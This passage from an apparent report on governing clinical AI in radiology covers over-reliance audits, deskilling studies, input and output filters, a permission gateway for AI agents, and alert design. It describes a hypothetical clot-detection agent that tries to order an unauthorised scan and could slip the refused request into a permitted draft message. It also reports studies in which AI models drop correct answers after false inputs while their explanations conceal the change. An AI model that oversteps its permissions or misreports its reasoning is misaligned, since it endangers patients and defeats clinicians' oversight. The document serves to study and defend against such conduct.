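The AI was wrong on 23 of the 400 scans, and the radiologists followed it on 15 of those, so over-reliance is 65%. The 15 include five of the six clots the AI missed, and those five patients went without treatment. The radiologists rejected 12 of the AI's 377 correct results, so under-reliance is 3%. A manager who looked only at agreement, which is 380 out of 400, or 95%, might think all is well.

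The log without the true diagnoses would show that radiologists agreed with 60 of 71 flags (85%) and 320 of 329 negative results (97%). These rates are almost the same as in the field study, but the radiologists in the study did not necessarily over-rely to the same extent. Even someone who knew that the software had made 17 false flags and missed six clots could only say that over-reliance was between 26% and 100%. It would be 26% if the radiologists had rejected 11 of the false flags and found all six missed clots, and 100% if all 20 disagreements were radiologists' mistakes.

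Auditors can use the first answers stored by the sign-off screen to see how many of the 15 errors the radiologists would have made without the AI. Suppose the first answer was correct on nine of the 15 scans where the radiologist followed a wrong AI result, and on all eight where the radiologist rejected one. The radiologists then changed nine of 17 correct first answers, or 53%, to match a wrong AI result. On the other six scans, the radiologist was already wrong before seeing the AI result. Checking the marks more carefully would have done little to prevent those six errors, but better training in reading these scans might have helped.

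### Why the reference diagnosis must be independent of the AI

An audit cannot detect over-reliance if it takes the "true" diagnosis from the signed report, which is the easiest source, because the AI then counts as wrong only when the radiologist disagreed with it. In the invented month, that would mean 20 wrong AI results, all rejected, and over-reliance of zero. It would be zero in any month, however blindly the radiologists followed the software. A second reader who can see the AI's marks or the first report causes a milder form of the same problem.

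The choice of reference can change the result, even when the reference is independent. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. The researchers scored the same decisions twice, once against labels from the public image collection that had also supplied the AI's training labels, and once against the judgements of a panel of one qualified radiologist and two residents. The panel worked without seeing those labels or the AI's output, and judged 23 of the 50 images indeterminate.

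| | Collection's labels (50 images) | Panel's diagnoses (27 clear images) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 60.4% | 78.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 65.3% | 80.8% |
| Over-reliance, as a share of all decisions | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Over-reliance, as a share of wrong AI results | 52% | 35% |
| Under-reliance, as a share of correct AI results | 27% | 15% |

The last two rows show the published shares recalculated with the formulas above. The gain in accuracy was statistically significant under the collection's labels, but not under the panel's labels in the main analysis. The fall in over-reliance came partly from leaving out the doubtful images and partly from changing the labels on the others.

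How Baltay and colleagues classified indeterminate images reversed the conclusion about which errors the students mostly accepted. When they counted these images as healthy, the students had accepted a false finding in 247 of the 354 cases of over-reliance. When they counted them as diseased, the students had accepted a missed finding in all 533 cases.

The participants were students and the image set was small, so the percentages can't be applied to radiologists. The panel may not have been closer to the truth, since its members agreed poorly before they discussed the images. But the experiment shows that a department could reach opposite conclusions about its staff from the same decisions. A department auditing clot detection will meet similar cases, such as a possible clot in a tiny branch artery. It should keep "uncertain" as a separate category and report the rates both with those scans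 counted as positive and with them counted as negative.

### Checks that a department can run

*Augmentation or erosion?* treats disagreement rates and audits of unaided skill as proposals that still need validation. The methods below are therefore reasonable practice, but they have not been proven to make patients safer.

#### Blind second readings

A second radiologist reads a sample of scans without seeing the AI result or the signed report. When the second reading differs from the report, a third radiologist decides, using any later test results.

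Many departments would naturally review only the scans on which the AI and the radiologist disagreed. That would miss all over-reliance, because over-reliance produces agreement. The sample has to include agreed scans, preferably with more from the groups where errors are common. For the invented month, it might look like this:

| Group | Scans in the log | Second readings | Wrong AI results expected in the sample |
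|---|---|---|---|
| AI and radiologist disagreed | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Radiologist accepted a flag | 60 | 30 | 5 |
| Neither found a clot | 320 | 80 | 1 or 2 |

The department estimates the monthly totals by doubling the count from the second group and multiplying the count from the third by four. If checking a scan only for clots takes three minutes, the 130 readings take six and a half hours a month.

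The third group contains the most dangerous errors and is the hardest to measure. In about one month in four, a sample of this size would include none of the five clots that both the AI and the radiologist missed. The department should pool at least several months of results before drawing a conclusion. It should also do the second readings promptly, while finding a missed clot can still help the patient.

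#### Cases with known answers

A department can also repeat the experiments described earlier using old scans with settled diagnoses, including some that its software got wrong. Radiologists then see many more AI errors per hour than in routine work. Half of them should start with the AI and half without it, to avoid the order effect that weakened the eye-tracking experiment on missed cancers. The results show whether radiologists can recognise the software's mistakes, but not whether they do so late in a busy shift.

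#### Trends for each reader

A radiologist's rejection rate can be misleading when it is based on only a few flags. In the field study, the median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month once the AI was in use, which is about seven flags a year at the study's average flag rate. A radiologist with a true rejection rate of 16% would have about a 30% chance of rejecting none of those seven, so some of the differences between readers in the study are probably due to chance. An estimate based on 100 flags is more useful, but still only accurate to within about seven percentage points either way.

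Rejection and agreement rates also don't show which radiologists read more accurately. Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0%, but without a reference diagnosis nobody can say which group made fewer mistakes. The study also measured how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's key image. Those who did so least and those who did so most both agreed with about 81% of flags, while a group in between agreed with 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who did so least bypassed the AI and those who did so most examined it critically, which would mean that opposite habits produced the same agreement rate.

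If a radiologist's rate of agreement with the AI changes, the department should review some of the scans they read. It should not set a target for agreement, because a radiologist can always meet one by following the AI.

#### Reasons for disagreement

These reviews are more useful when radiologists record the reasons for their decisions. If a radiologist rejects 12 flags because of breathing blur and the second reader finds clots in four of them, the department knows what to teach. If the second reader agrees with all 12 rejections, the department has a specific problem to report to the vendor.

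*Augmentation or erosion?* relays advice from a 2026 opinion article by Sokol that clinicians should be able to justify accepting an AI recommendation as well as rejecting it, with a reason other than that the system produced it. Each month, the second reader could ask for a written reason on a few scans where the clinician agreed with the AI. Asking for one on every such scan would slow the work and soon fill the log with stock phrases.

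### Loss of unaided skill

An audit of AI-assisted reading can show good results even as radiologists become worse at reading scans without AI. They still need that skill when the software fails or when a scan falls outside its authorised scope, as the 15-year-old's chest CT did.

The main evidence of such a loss is the Polish colonoscopy study described earlier, in which experienced doctors' detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points after their centres adopted it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Healthcare in Europe quotes Omer Ahmad of University College London, who called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that once the centres had the software, they randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without AI, so doctors were not simply saving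 it for harder patients. However, the comparison of the months before and after adoption was not randomised.

On Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so heavier workloads might explain the fall in detection. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the patients differed in ways that affect detection, and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Neither the number of growths found per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

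The journal also printed several letters, including *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, in which van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish deferring to a wrong suggestion from "skill reallocation", where doctors practise a task less because a tool does it reliably and focus on other work instead. They consider such reallocation unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or misleading. The Polish researchers replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses. They added that if using AI makes doctors worse without it, the control group in a randomised trial could also do worse, making the AI's benefit look larger than it is.

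A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
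|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. This does not rule out a loss of skill, because the range of uncertainty for the experienced group includes a fall to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. That group also gained nothing from the AI, so its members may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The inexperienced group had more than a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss.

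Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors did their unaided colonoscopies while using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegians did theirs after they no longer had AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura's team in which detection without AI did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls that study a reassuring signal, though experience gained over the three years could again have hidden a loss.

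#### How far this carries over to reading scans

Colonoscopy and radiology both depend on searching images for small abnormalities, and AI can change where doctors look. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI's marks may search less thoroughly when the AI is unavailable. But an endoscopist must also steer the camera and expose the bowel wall, and will miss any growth that never comes into view, whereas a radiologist has the complete scan and can go back to any slice. The colonoscopy findings are a good reason for radiology departments to check for a loss of skill, but they don't show how large that loss would be.

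van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and scheduling "AI-off practice", in which doctors do routine work or simulations with the system disabled. In the invented hospital, the first answers already provide a running measure of reading before the marks appear. They may underestimate a radiologist's skill, because someone who knows that the AI result is coming may search less carefully. Comparing them with readings from AI-off sessions would show how much of any decline comes from reduced effort. For patients' safety, the software can keep running in the background during these sessions and show its result once the radiologist has finished.

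By the standard formula, a department would need about 490 scans with clots in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 84%. The hypothetical hospital sees 60 such scans a month, so each period would last about eight months even if every scan had an independent diagnosis. No single radiologist reads enough of these scans to be judged fairly, but the department as a whole could track its unaided accuracy from year to year.

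## Detecting and blocking actions outside the authorised scope

An audit of reliance measures how well a department's radiologists handle the scans the assistant is supposed to read. It would not have stopped the assistant from analysing the 15-year-old's chest CT or trying to order a follow-up scan. Preventing such events requires checks at three points.

| Out-of-scope event | Example | When to check | What to check against |
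|---|---|---|---|
| An input the tool may not read | The 15-year-old's routine chest CT | Before the scan reaches the software | Rules on age, scan type and protocol, and tests on the image |
| An output it may not give | A mark for a torn aorta | Before the result reaches the radiologist | The list of permitted findings |
| An action it may not take | An order for a follow-up scan | Before the request reaches another hospital system | The permission table |

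The assistant's attempted order began with a scan it was entitled to read. Passing one check therefore shouldn't exempt anything from the next.

### Rules based on the image file's header

Medical images normally come in a standard format called DICOM, in which each file has a header with details such as the patient's date of birth, the scan date, the body part and the scanner settings. A short program can work out the patient's age from the two dates and block scans of anyone under 18 before the AI software opens them. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a layer of software that would apply such rules to every medical AI tool in a hospital. In one example, this layer blocks a CT screening tool when the scanner settings in the header fall outside the range on which the tool was validated.

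The age rule matters because software trained on adults can fail badly on children. The review *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* describes a chest X-ray product that did well on children overall but found only half of the collapsed lungs in those under two. Adjusting its threshold for children raised this to 60%. In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, researchers trained models on adult X-rays to detect an enlarged heart. Among healthy children under 11, the models raised false alarms more often the younger the child was.

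The assistant's error rates on a 15-year-old's CT remain unknown, and neither result is much help in estimating them. According to the 2025 paper *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, none of the detection products the FDA had cleared by then was specifically authorised for children.

Headers are less dependable for the scan type and protocol. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, checked the headers of 22,274 chest X-rays for the projection, the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The series description gave the projection for only 56.5% of them, and in 2.9% of those it would have labelled a side view as a frontal one. MRI has long had this problem too, and *Magnetic Resonance Imaging Sequence Identification Using a Metadata Learning Approach* cites an earlier report of false headers in over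 15% of images.

Some of these errors come from sensible decisions at the scanner. *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research* explains that staff sometimes choose a preset protocol meant for another body part because it suits the patient's anatomy. The header may then list the wrong body part.

A missing entry is easy to detect, and the rule can hold the scan back. But if 44% of headers lacked the entry, as in Selby's data, the rule would hold back so many scans that staff would probably switch it off. A wrong entry is more dangerous because the rule lets the scan through and nobody notices.

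Rules also have to apply to each series of images, since one examination can produce many. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* started with 17,911 scans from examinations done under a liver protocol. The researchers kept those whose description named the liver and removed partial, non-diagnostic and wrongly oriented scans, which left 1,890. A rule that checked only the examination's protocol would have let through all 17,911.

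The hospital can rely less on the header by also checking the image, but image labelling tools make mistakes too. *Evaluation of standardized DICOM labels assigned by a hybrid AI tool* reports that one tool recognised all 42 head CT examinations as CT. It named the right body part in 36 of the 41 it labelled by body part, and gave the wrong protocol label, which covers the use of contrast, in one of the 42. These numbers are small, but an error about contrast could send an unsuitable scan to the clot detector.

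### Tests for unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution test is a statistical test that can catch problems nobody has written a rule for. It estimates how much a new image differs from the images used to develop the software. A common method converts each image to a list of numbers, measures the distance between the new image's list and those of the development images, and rejects the new image if the distance exceeds a threshold.

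Published accuracy figures for detecting unfamiliar images depend heavily on how much those images differ from the ones the system is meant to read. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy and 2% false positives on 50 brain MRI images and 50 others, including photographs and X-rays. That amounts to one error in 100 images. The paper acknowledges that harder cases, such as brain CT or MRI slices with artefacts, have not yet been tested.

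With only 50 suitable images, the true rate of wrong rejections could plausibly be as high as 11%. The invented hospital does 400 lung-artery scans a month, so a 2% rate would hold back eight suitable scans a month and an 11% rate would hold back more than 40.

Outliers as obvious as a photograph do occur. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that pictures of the outside of the eye, or even chest X-rays, can end up in a workflow meant for retinal images. The 15-year-old's scan is much harder to recognise as an outlier because a teenager's chest looks a lot like a small adult's. The test might detect the missing contrast, but the hospital shouldn't expect it to detect the patient's age.

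Whether a scan counts as unfamiliar also depends on the tool. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) included CT scans from a public collection for detecting lung clots among its unfamiliar scans. These are ordinary input for the clot assistant but out of scope for software that outlines lung tumours. One of the study's measures is how many unsuitable scans pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of suitable ones pass.

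If a hospital receives 400 suitable scans a month, a test that passes 95% of them will wrongly hold back 20. If four unsuitable scans also arrived and the test caught them all, 20 of the 24 rejections would still be mistakes. The hospital should ask the vendor what share of unsuitable scans the test catches when it is set to pass 99% of suitable ones.

Another kind of test checks whether an image and its header disagree. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) trained a model to match MRI scans with their headers, then corrupted some of the headers. For severe errors, the area under the curve (the chance that the test rates a corrupted header as more suspicious than a clean one) was 0.976 to 0.997, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Subtle errors were harder to detect, and a single false protocol entry might well be subtle.

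### Language models as input checkers

A hospital might use a general model that accepts images and text to decide whether a scan is suitable. In *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts*, Avelar (2026) tested such models on 60 pairs of chest CT series. He removed slices from one series in each pair, or shifted its coverage, so that the two no longer showed the same part of the chest. Each model had to admit or refuse each pair. Some models then received a false header summary stating that the coverage was complete.

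The result depended on when the header arrived. The table covers defects that each model had correctly refused when given only the image, and both series use the same scale.

| Model | Admitted when the false header came with the image | Admitted when it came after the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 21% |
| Nemotron-3.5-VL | 43% | 100% |

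When the two Claude models received the false header before the image, the image corrected at least 98% of the errors the header had caused. The models tended to follow whichever source came last. A neutral request to confirm the decision reversed none of 1,072 correct refusals, so the models weren't simply changing their answers because they were questioned. Adding a sentence that told the model to trust the image over the header cut reversals of its earlier answer to 9% or less.

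The models also had trouble with defect-free scans. From the image alone, Haiku refused 55% of the defect-free pairs. A simple program with no machine learning compared the two images row by row and missed one of 360 artificial defects and none of 48 real ones. Avelar does not recommend language models for checking coverage; he chose the task because the right answer can be calculated exactly. He showed each model a single slice plane per series and tested no GPT or Gemini model.

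The hypothetical hospital should start with fixed rules. If it also adds a language model, it should test the model with contradictory headers presented in the same order as in routine use.

### What happens to the 15-year-old's scan

When a scan arrives from the archive, the program uses the date of birth and scan date in its header to calculate that the patient was 15, and holds the scan back. The patient's age is enough to block the scan, but the program should still run the remaining rules so that the log shows every reason for the decision. The scan's description is "CT chest", which is not on the list of permitted scan types, and the image check finds no contrast timed for the lung arteries.

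If a clerk had mistyped the year of birth and the technologist had chosen the preset for lung arteries, the scan would pass both header rules. Only the image check for contrast would be likely to stop it, so the hospital needs that check even though the age rule is simpler and more reliable.

In either case, the software does not run. The scan keeps its normal place in the queue, the screen shows that there is no AI result, and a radiologist reads the scan as usual.

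### Filtering the software's findings

The output check compares each finding with the hospital's list of permitted findings. This is easy when the software returns coded findings. The clot assistant is permitted to return only the code for suspected pulmonary embolism, so the check blocks any other code, along with its mark and draft text. If a software update switched on detection of aortic tears, the check would block the new marks until the hospital had tested and approved them.

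Free text is harder to filter than codes. A rule that blocks the word "aorta" would delete a harmless sentence about a normal aorta but let through "the large vessel beside the spine has a double wall". The filter should therefore check the codes before the drafting tool turns them into text.

The filter must also stop results that don't meet the tool's own conditions. Xu and colleagues specify a tool that estimates bone density from routine CT scans and withholds the estimate when image quality or the model's confidence is too low. Jabbour's experiment showed that clinicians can mistake a withheld result for a negative one, so the screen has to show that the result is missing.

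### Checking an action before it runs

An agent should not be able to act in hospital systems directly. It should send each request to a gateway, a separate program that looks up the request in the permission table and then allows it, holds it for approval or refuses it. The table needs a form that software can read. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a file in which each rule names who is acting, the action, what it affects, the conditions and the effect. The effect can be to allow, to deny or to require escalation to a person. The invented hospital's rules might look like this:

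| Request from the clot assistant | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Move a scan up the queue | The scan passed the input checks and has a flag | Allow |
| Save a draft sentence | Same patient, permitted finding | Allow |
| Put the sentence in the report, or message the referring doctor | A radiologist has approved this exact text | Allow; otherwise hold |
| Open a patient's record | Same patient as the scan | Allow; otherwise refuse |
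| Order a test or drug, or sign a report | None | Refuse |
| Anything else | None | Refuse |

The last row matters because written rules nearly always have gaps. Mavračić's clinical example is an assistant that suggests how urgently a patient needs care. It may act alone if the risk score is below 0.6, its confidence is at least 0.8, the vital signs are present and there is no warning sign. It must escalate if its confidence is low, vital signs are missing, there is a warning sign, or the patient is 65 or over and has chest pain.

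None of the rules printed in the paper covers a 40-year-old with a risk score of 0.9, high confidence and no warning sign. Two of them contradict each other for a 70-year-old with chest pain and a low risk score. The gateway therefore needs a default for requests that match no rule, and it should apply the stricter rule when two conflict.

#### What happens to the attempted order

After analysing an adult's lung-artery scan, the assistant sends a request to order a repeat CT. The request lists the assistant's account, the action, the patient and the order details. The gateway looks up the rule on orders and rejects the request, so no order is created in the hospital's system. The radiologist still has the finding that prompted the request and can order the scan if the patient needs it.

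The account's own rights are a second barrier if the gateway fails. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter on governing clinical agents, recommends the SMART on FHIR authorisation standard, which can limit an account to certain types of data, certain patients and a set period. Under the chapter's guidance, an agent could place orders if a person explicitly approved each one, so the invented hospital's ban is stricter.

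Neither barrier can detect what the agent is trying to achieve. After the refusal, the assistant could still put "please book a repeat CT" in its draft message to the referring doctor, because drafting that message is a permitted type of action. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* calls this scope creep and gives the example of an agent that is meant only to route messages but drafts an unrequested message to a patient. The radiologist who approves the message may notice the request for a scan. The hospital can also limit what a message may contain, and suspend the account if it keeps sending requests that the gateway refuses.

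An approval should apply only to the text or order that the clinician saw. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that calculates a short code, called a hash, from each approved action. The hash changes if anything in the action changes, so if an agent altered a message after the radiologist approved it, the codes would no longer match and the gateway would not send it. A second hash is calculated from the patient data used for the proposal, so the gateway can detect a plan based on old information.

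### Refusing an action compared with reporting it afterwards

Refusing an out-of-scope scan order leaves nothing to undo and doesn't depend on anyone's attention at that moment. If the hospital instead let the order through and alerted someone afterwards, the booking system might already have booked a slot and written to the patient before anyone read the alert. Staff would then have to cancel the order, release the slot and explain the mistake to the patient. If nobody read the alert in time, the patient would have an unnecessary scan.

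*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* accepts review after the fact only if actions are easy to reverse, there are too many to approve one by one, and there is a reliable way to spot unusual ones. Reordering the queue only partly meets the first condition, because staff can restore the original sequence but not the time a patient has lost. An order for a drug or a scan doesn't meet it at all once staff have carried it out.

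#### When a refusal causes harm

Refusals can also harm patients, mainly by delaying urgent findings. Suppose an out-of-distribution test wrongly holds back 2% of the hospital's 400 lung-artery scans a month, or eight scans. About one of those eight patients would have a clot. In the queueing model described earlier, flagged scans waited about two minutes and the rest about 49, so a scan showing a clot that the software would have flagged could wait about 47 minutes longer. The harm is serious but limited, because a radiologist still reads every scan.

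Blocking an output can hide a real emergency. Suppose the updated software detects a torn aorta, and the filter blocks the finding because nobody at the hospital has tested that function. The finding may well be false, but if it is true, the patient could die within hours while the hospital stores a warning that no clinician has seen. It is safest to keep untested functions switched off. If the software produces an untested finding anyway, the filter should label it as untested and hold it for prompt review by a radiologist rather than delete it.

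Messages awaiting approval need a time limit. In ClinGuard's example of discharge to a nursing home, the system escalates if the home has not acknowledged a referral within four hours. For a clot in the lung, the limit should be minutes, after which the request should go to another radiologist. The request should never take effect just because nobody answered.

Some emergencies justify an exception, which should expire automatically. In Mavračić's clinical example, remote clinics can use a 12-hour override if two people approve it. A small department may not have two suitable people at night, so it should agree on an alternative in advance.

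The gateway can also fail. ClinGuard is designed to authorise nothing if it cannot confirm the version of its rules or write to its log. That is right for orders and messages, but it would also stop the assistant from reordering the queue, so a patient with a clot would no longer be moved ahead of earlier arrivals. The hospital needs a procedure for working without the assistant, and staff should practise it before the first failure.

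### What the log must hold

Investigators can reconstruct an event only if the log recorded it at the time. The entries for the hospital's two events might look like this:

| Field | The 15-year-old's scan | The attempted order |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:42:07 | 14:15:31 |
| Who asked | Routing service, for CT scanner 2 | Clot assistant's account, software version 4.2 |
| Which patient | Hospital number | Hospital number |
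| Input | Scan number and hash, age 15, "CT chest", no timed contrast | Scan number and hash, the finding, full text of the order |
| Rule and version | Age, scan type and contrast rules, version 3 | Rule on orders, version 3 |
| Decision | Held back; software did not run | Refused; no order created |
| Clinician's response | Radiologist read the scan without AI | Radiologist reviewed the finding and ordered no scan |

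Without the rule's version, an investigator could not tell whether the gateway had failed or had correctly applied a rule that has since changed. The clinician's response helps show whether the refusal was right. If radiologists repeatedly place the refused orders themselves, the rule may be too strict, or the radiologists may be following the agent's suggestions too readily.

The log should include permitted actions as well as refusals, because a log of refusals alone would never show an action that the rules wrongly allowed.

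Logs need protection from later changes. In ClinGuard, each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so an old entry that has been altered no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. Someone with enough access could still delete the newest entries or replace the whole log, so Wu and colleagues also require the hospital to publish the latest hash regularly to an outside party.

Mavračić's clinical example keeps logs for a year. For imaging, that is safer than the six-month minimum in EU law, because the consequences of a missed or unnecessary follow-up may take many months to appear.

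### What researchers have tested so far

None of these proposals has evidence that it benefits patients. Clinical Harness is an architecture without published data or code, and its nine example tools for osteoporosis are specifications rather than working products. Mavračić supplies a file format, a program that checks whether a file is complete and consistent, and worked examples. A file can pass that check and still contain a medically wrong rule.

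ClinGuard has been through the most testing, though none of it in live care. Wu and colleagues took 300 proposals for discharging patients to nursing homes, 200 of them for synthetic patients and 100 based on real hospital records. They planted five kinds of fault in each:

- a missing prerequisite;
- an invented policy number;
- a skipped checkpoint;
- out-of-date patient data;
- partly finished work reported as complete.

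A fault counted as intercepted only if the relevant check fired on the faulty proposal and not on the original. ClinGuard intercepted 91.1% of faults in the synthetic cases and 87.4% in the real ones. In the synthetic cases, it intercepted at least 99% of four kinds of fault but only 56.5% of missing prerequisites. The originals already lacked required documents, so the check often fired on both versions.

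However, no proposal in the tests reached approval, partly because of those missing documents, so the results don't show how often ClinGuard would let a proper action through. This is a serious gap, because a gateway that refused everything would also stop every bad order, but staff would soon find a way around it. Wu and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier system that intercepted all 162 staged attacks but was never tested on harmless messages.

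The faults were also ones that ClinGuard's rules were written to detect, so real mistakes may be harder to catch. The checks added about a tenth of a second to transactions that took around 25 seconds. Wu and colleagues claim no clinical benefit and plan a trial at Duke University's hospitals. Three of them have applied for a patent on the methods.

Xu's and Wu's teams both recommend running a new system silently at first, so that it records what it would have blocked without blocking anything. The invented hospital could do this for a few months and have a radiologist review every recorded refusal. This would give the hospital a local rate of wrong refusals, which is missing from the ClinGuard tests.

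### Why an agent's own explanation is not enough

The proposals differ on whether agents should enforce the rules themselves. Mavračić envisages agents that read their own policy file and check themselves against it, although a separate gateway could also use the file. Wu's and Xu's teams keep enforcement outside the agent, and a small experiment from August 2026 supports this approach.

In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) gave agents 20 radiology images, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent first answered from the image alone. It then received a false finding, either as the result of an image analysis tool it had chosen to use or as a written statement attributed to a radiologist. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct first answer.

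| Model | After a false tool result | After a false statement attributed to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

Opus 5, which the vendor ranks as the strongest model, rarely followed the tool but usually followed the supposed radiologist. The other three models made fewer errors when instructed to check automated findings against the image, but the sample was too small to establish an effect.

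The agents almost never mentioned the conflict in their explanations. They abandoned correct answers in 11 combinations of model and test condition. In ten of these, no explanation recorded any disagreement with the false finding, and in the other, two of 13 did. In one case, Opus 5 first described a normally domed diaphragm, but after the false statement it reported that the dome was gone, in agreement with the radiologist. Anyone who read only the final explanation would have taken it for a confident reading of the image.

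This was a pilot study, and Roy and colleagues ran only 20 cases instead of the planned 251, so the percentages are very imprecise. All four models came from one company. The comparison between the tool and the radiologist is also confounded. The agent had to request the tool's result, which was structured data, while the radiologist's statement arrived unrequested as ordinary text, so the difference may be due to the format rather than the source. Sonnet 5 did not call the tool in seven of its 15 cases, and Roy and colleagues counted these as cases where it resisted the tool. Sonnet 5, one of the models tested, also judged whether the explanations mentioned a conflict, and no person checked its judgements.

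The experiment also does not show that agents can generally resist false tool results. In Avelar's test, a false header delivered as a tool result led agents to reverse between 52% and 99% of their correct refusals, depending on the model and the display. Both experiments show that an agent may drop a correct answer when contradictory information arrives later.

An agent's explanation is poor evidence of how it reached a decision. The gateway should record each input, tool result and answer as it occurs, so that an investigator can see when the answer changed and which input or tool result came just before. It should also accept a radiologist's approval only from that radiologist's own account, and ignore claims of approval made in text.

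## Designing the alert

The gateway can refuse the assistant's order without anyone noticing, but somebody may still need to know about the attempt. No published trial appears to have tested how best to tell staff about an out-of-scope AI action. So far there are only proposals, such as the gateway that Wu and colleagues have yet to use in live care. One interviewee told Aránguiz Dias and colleagues, "We don't like autonomy here," and hospitals have few autonomous agents on which to test such alerts.

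A hospital therefore has to borrow from research on older alerts, mainly drug-interaction warnings, sepsis alerts and bedside alarms.

### Evidence from older clinical alerts

Drug warnings have the longest record. A message appears when a doctor prescribes a drug that may interact with another or to which the patient may be allergic, and the doctor can override it by prescribing the drug anyway. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts. Pharmacists or physicians who later checked the records judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. For drug interactions alone, the range was 0% to 95%.

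An override rate on its own doesn't show whether an alert works. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that primary care clinicians accepted 40% of 24,849 drug interaction alerts. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and found 68% of them appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may also act on a warning after overriding it, for example by ordering a heart tracing to check for the side effect. The same paper cites a study in which clinicians overrode 87% of the interaction alerts in the highest severity class, so labelling an alert "severe" doesn't guarantee that clinicians will pay attention to it.

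Alert fatigue is the decline in response that follows many false or unimportant alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues looked for its causes in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, 2017). A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year, such as prompts to give a vaccine, as well as about 1,000 drug alerts. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one. Acceptance fell by 10% when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient rose by five percentage points. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. The researchers adjusted for how many illnesses patients had, but the study was observational, so clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways.

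The number of alerts clinicians receive seems to affect their response more than how familiar each alert is. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found no decline in response over time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes an alert used only for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 63% of these alerts, and the yearly figure stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. However, Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which the response to an alert about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% in 36 weeks. A hospital should still reduce the number of alerts and repeats before it tries to make old alerts look new.

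#### Interruptive and passive alerts

An interruptive alert stops the user's work until they respond, while a passive alert appears on the screen but needs no response. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues compared the two in a randomised trial at neurology clinics in Tennessee (*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, 2025). When a statistical model identified a patient as being at raised risk of attempting suicide, the clinician got either a pop-up and an icon (289 visits) or only the icon (307 visits).

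| | Pop-up and icon | Icon only |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician decided to assess the patient's suicide risk | 42% | 4% |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 22% | 4% |

The first row may overstate the pop-up's effect, because the researchers recorded decisions through the alert itself and would have missed a clinician who saw the icon and assessed the patient without clicking on it. The second row still shows a large difference. In the previous year, without any alert, clinicians at the same clinics had documented an assessment for 8% of similar visits, so the icon apparently had no effect. The trial could not show whether the pop-up protected patients, because neither group had any suicide attempts or related emergencies afterwards.

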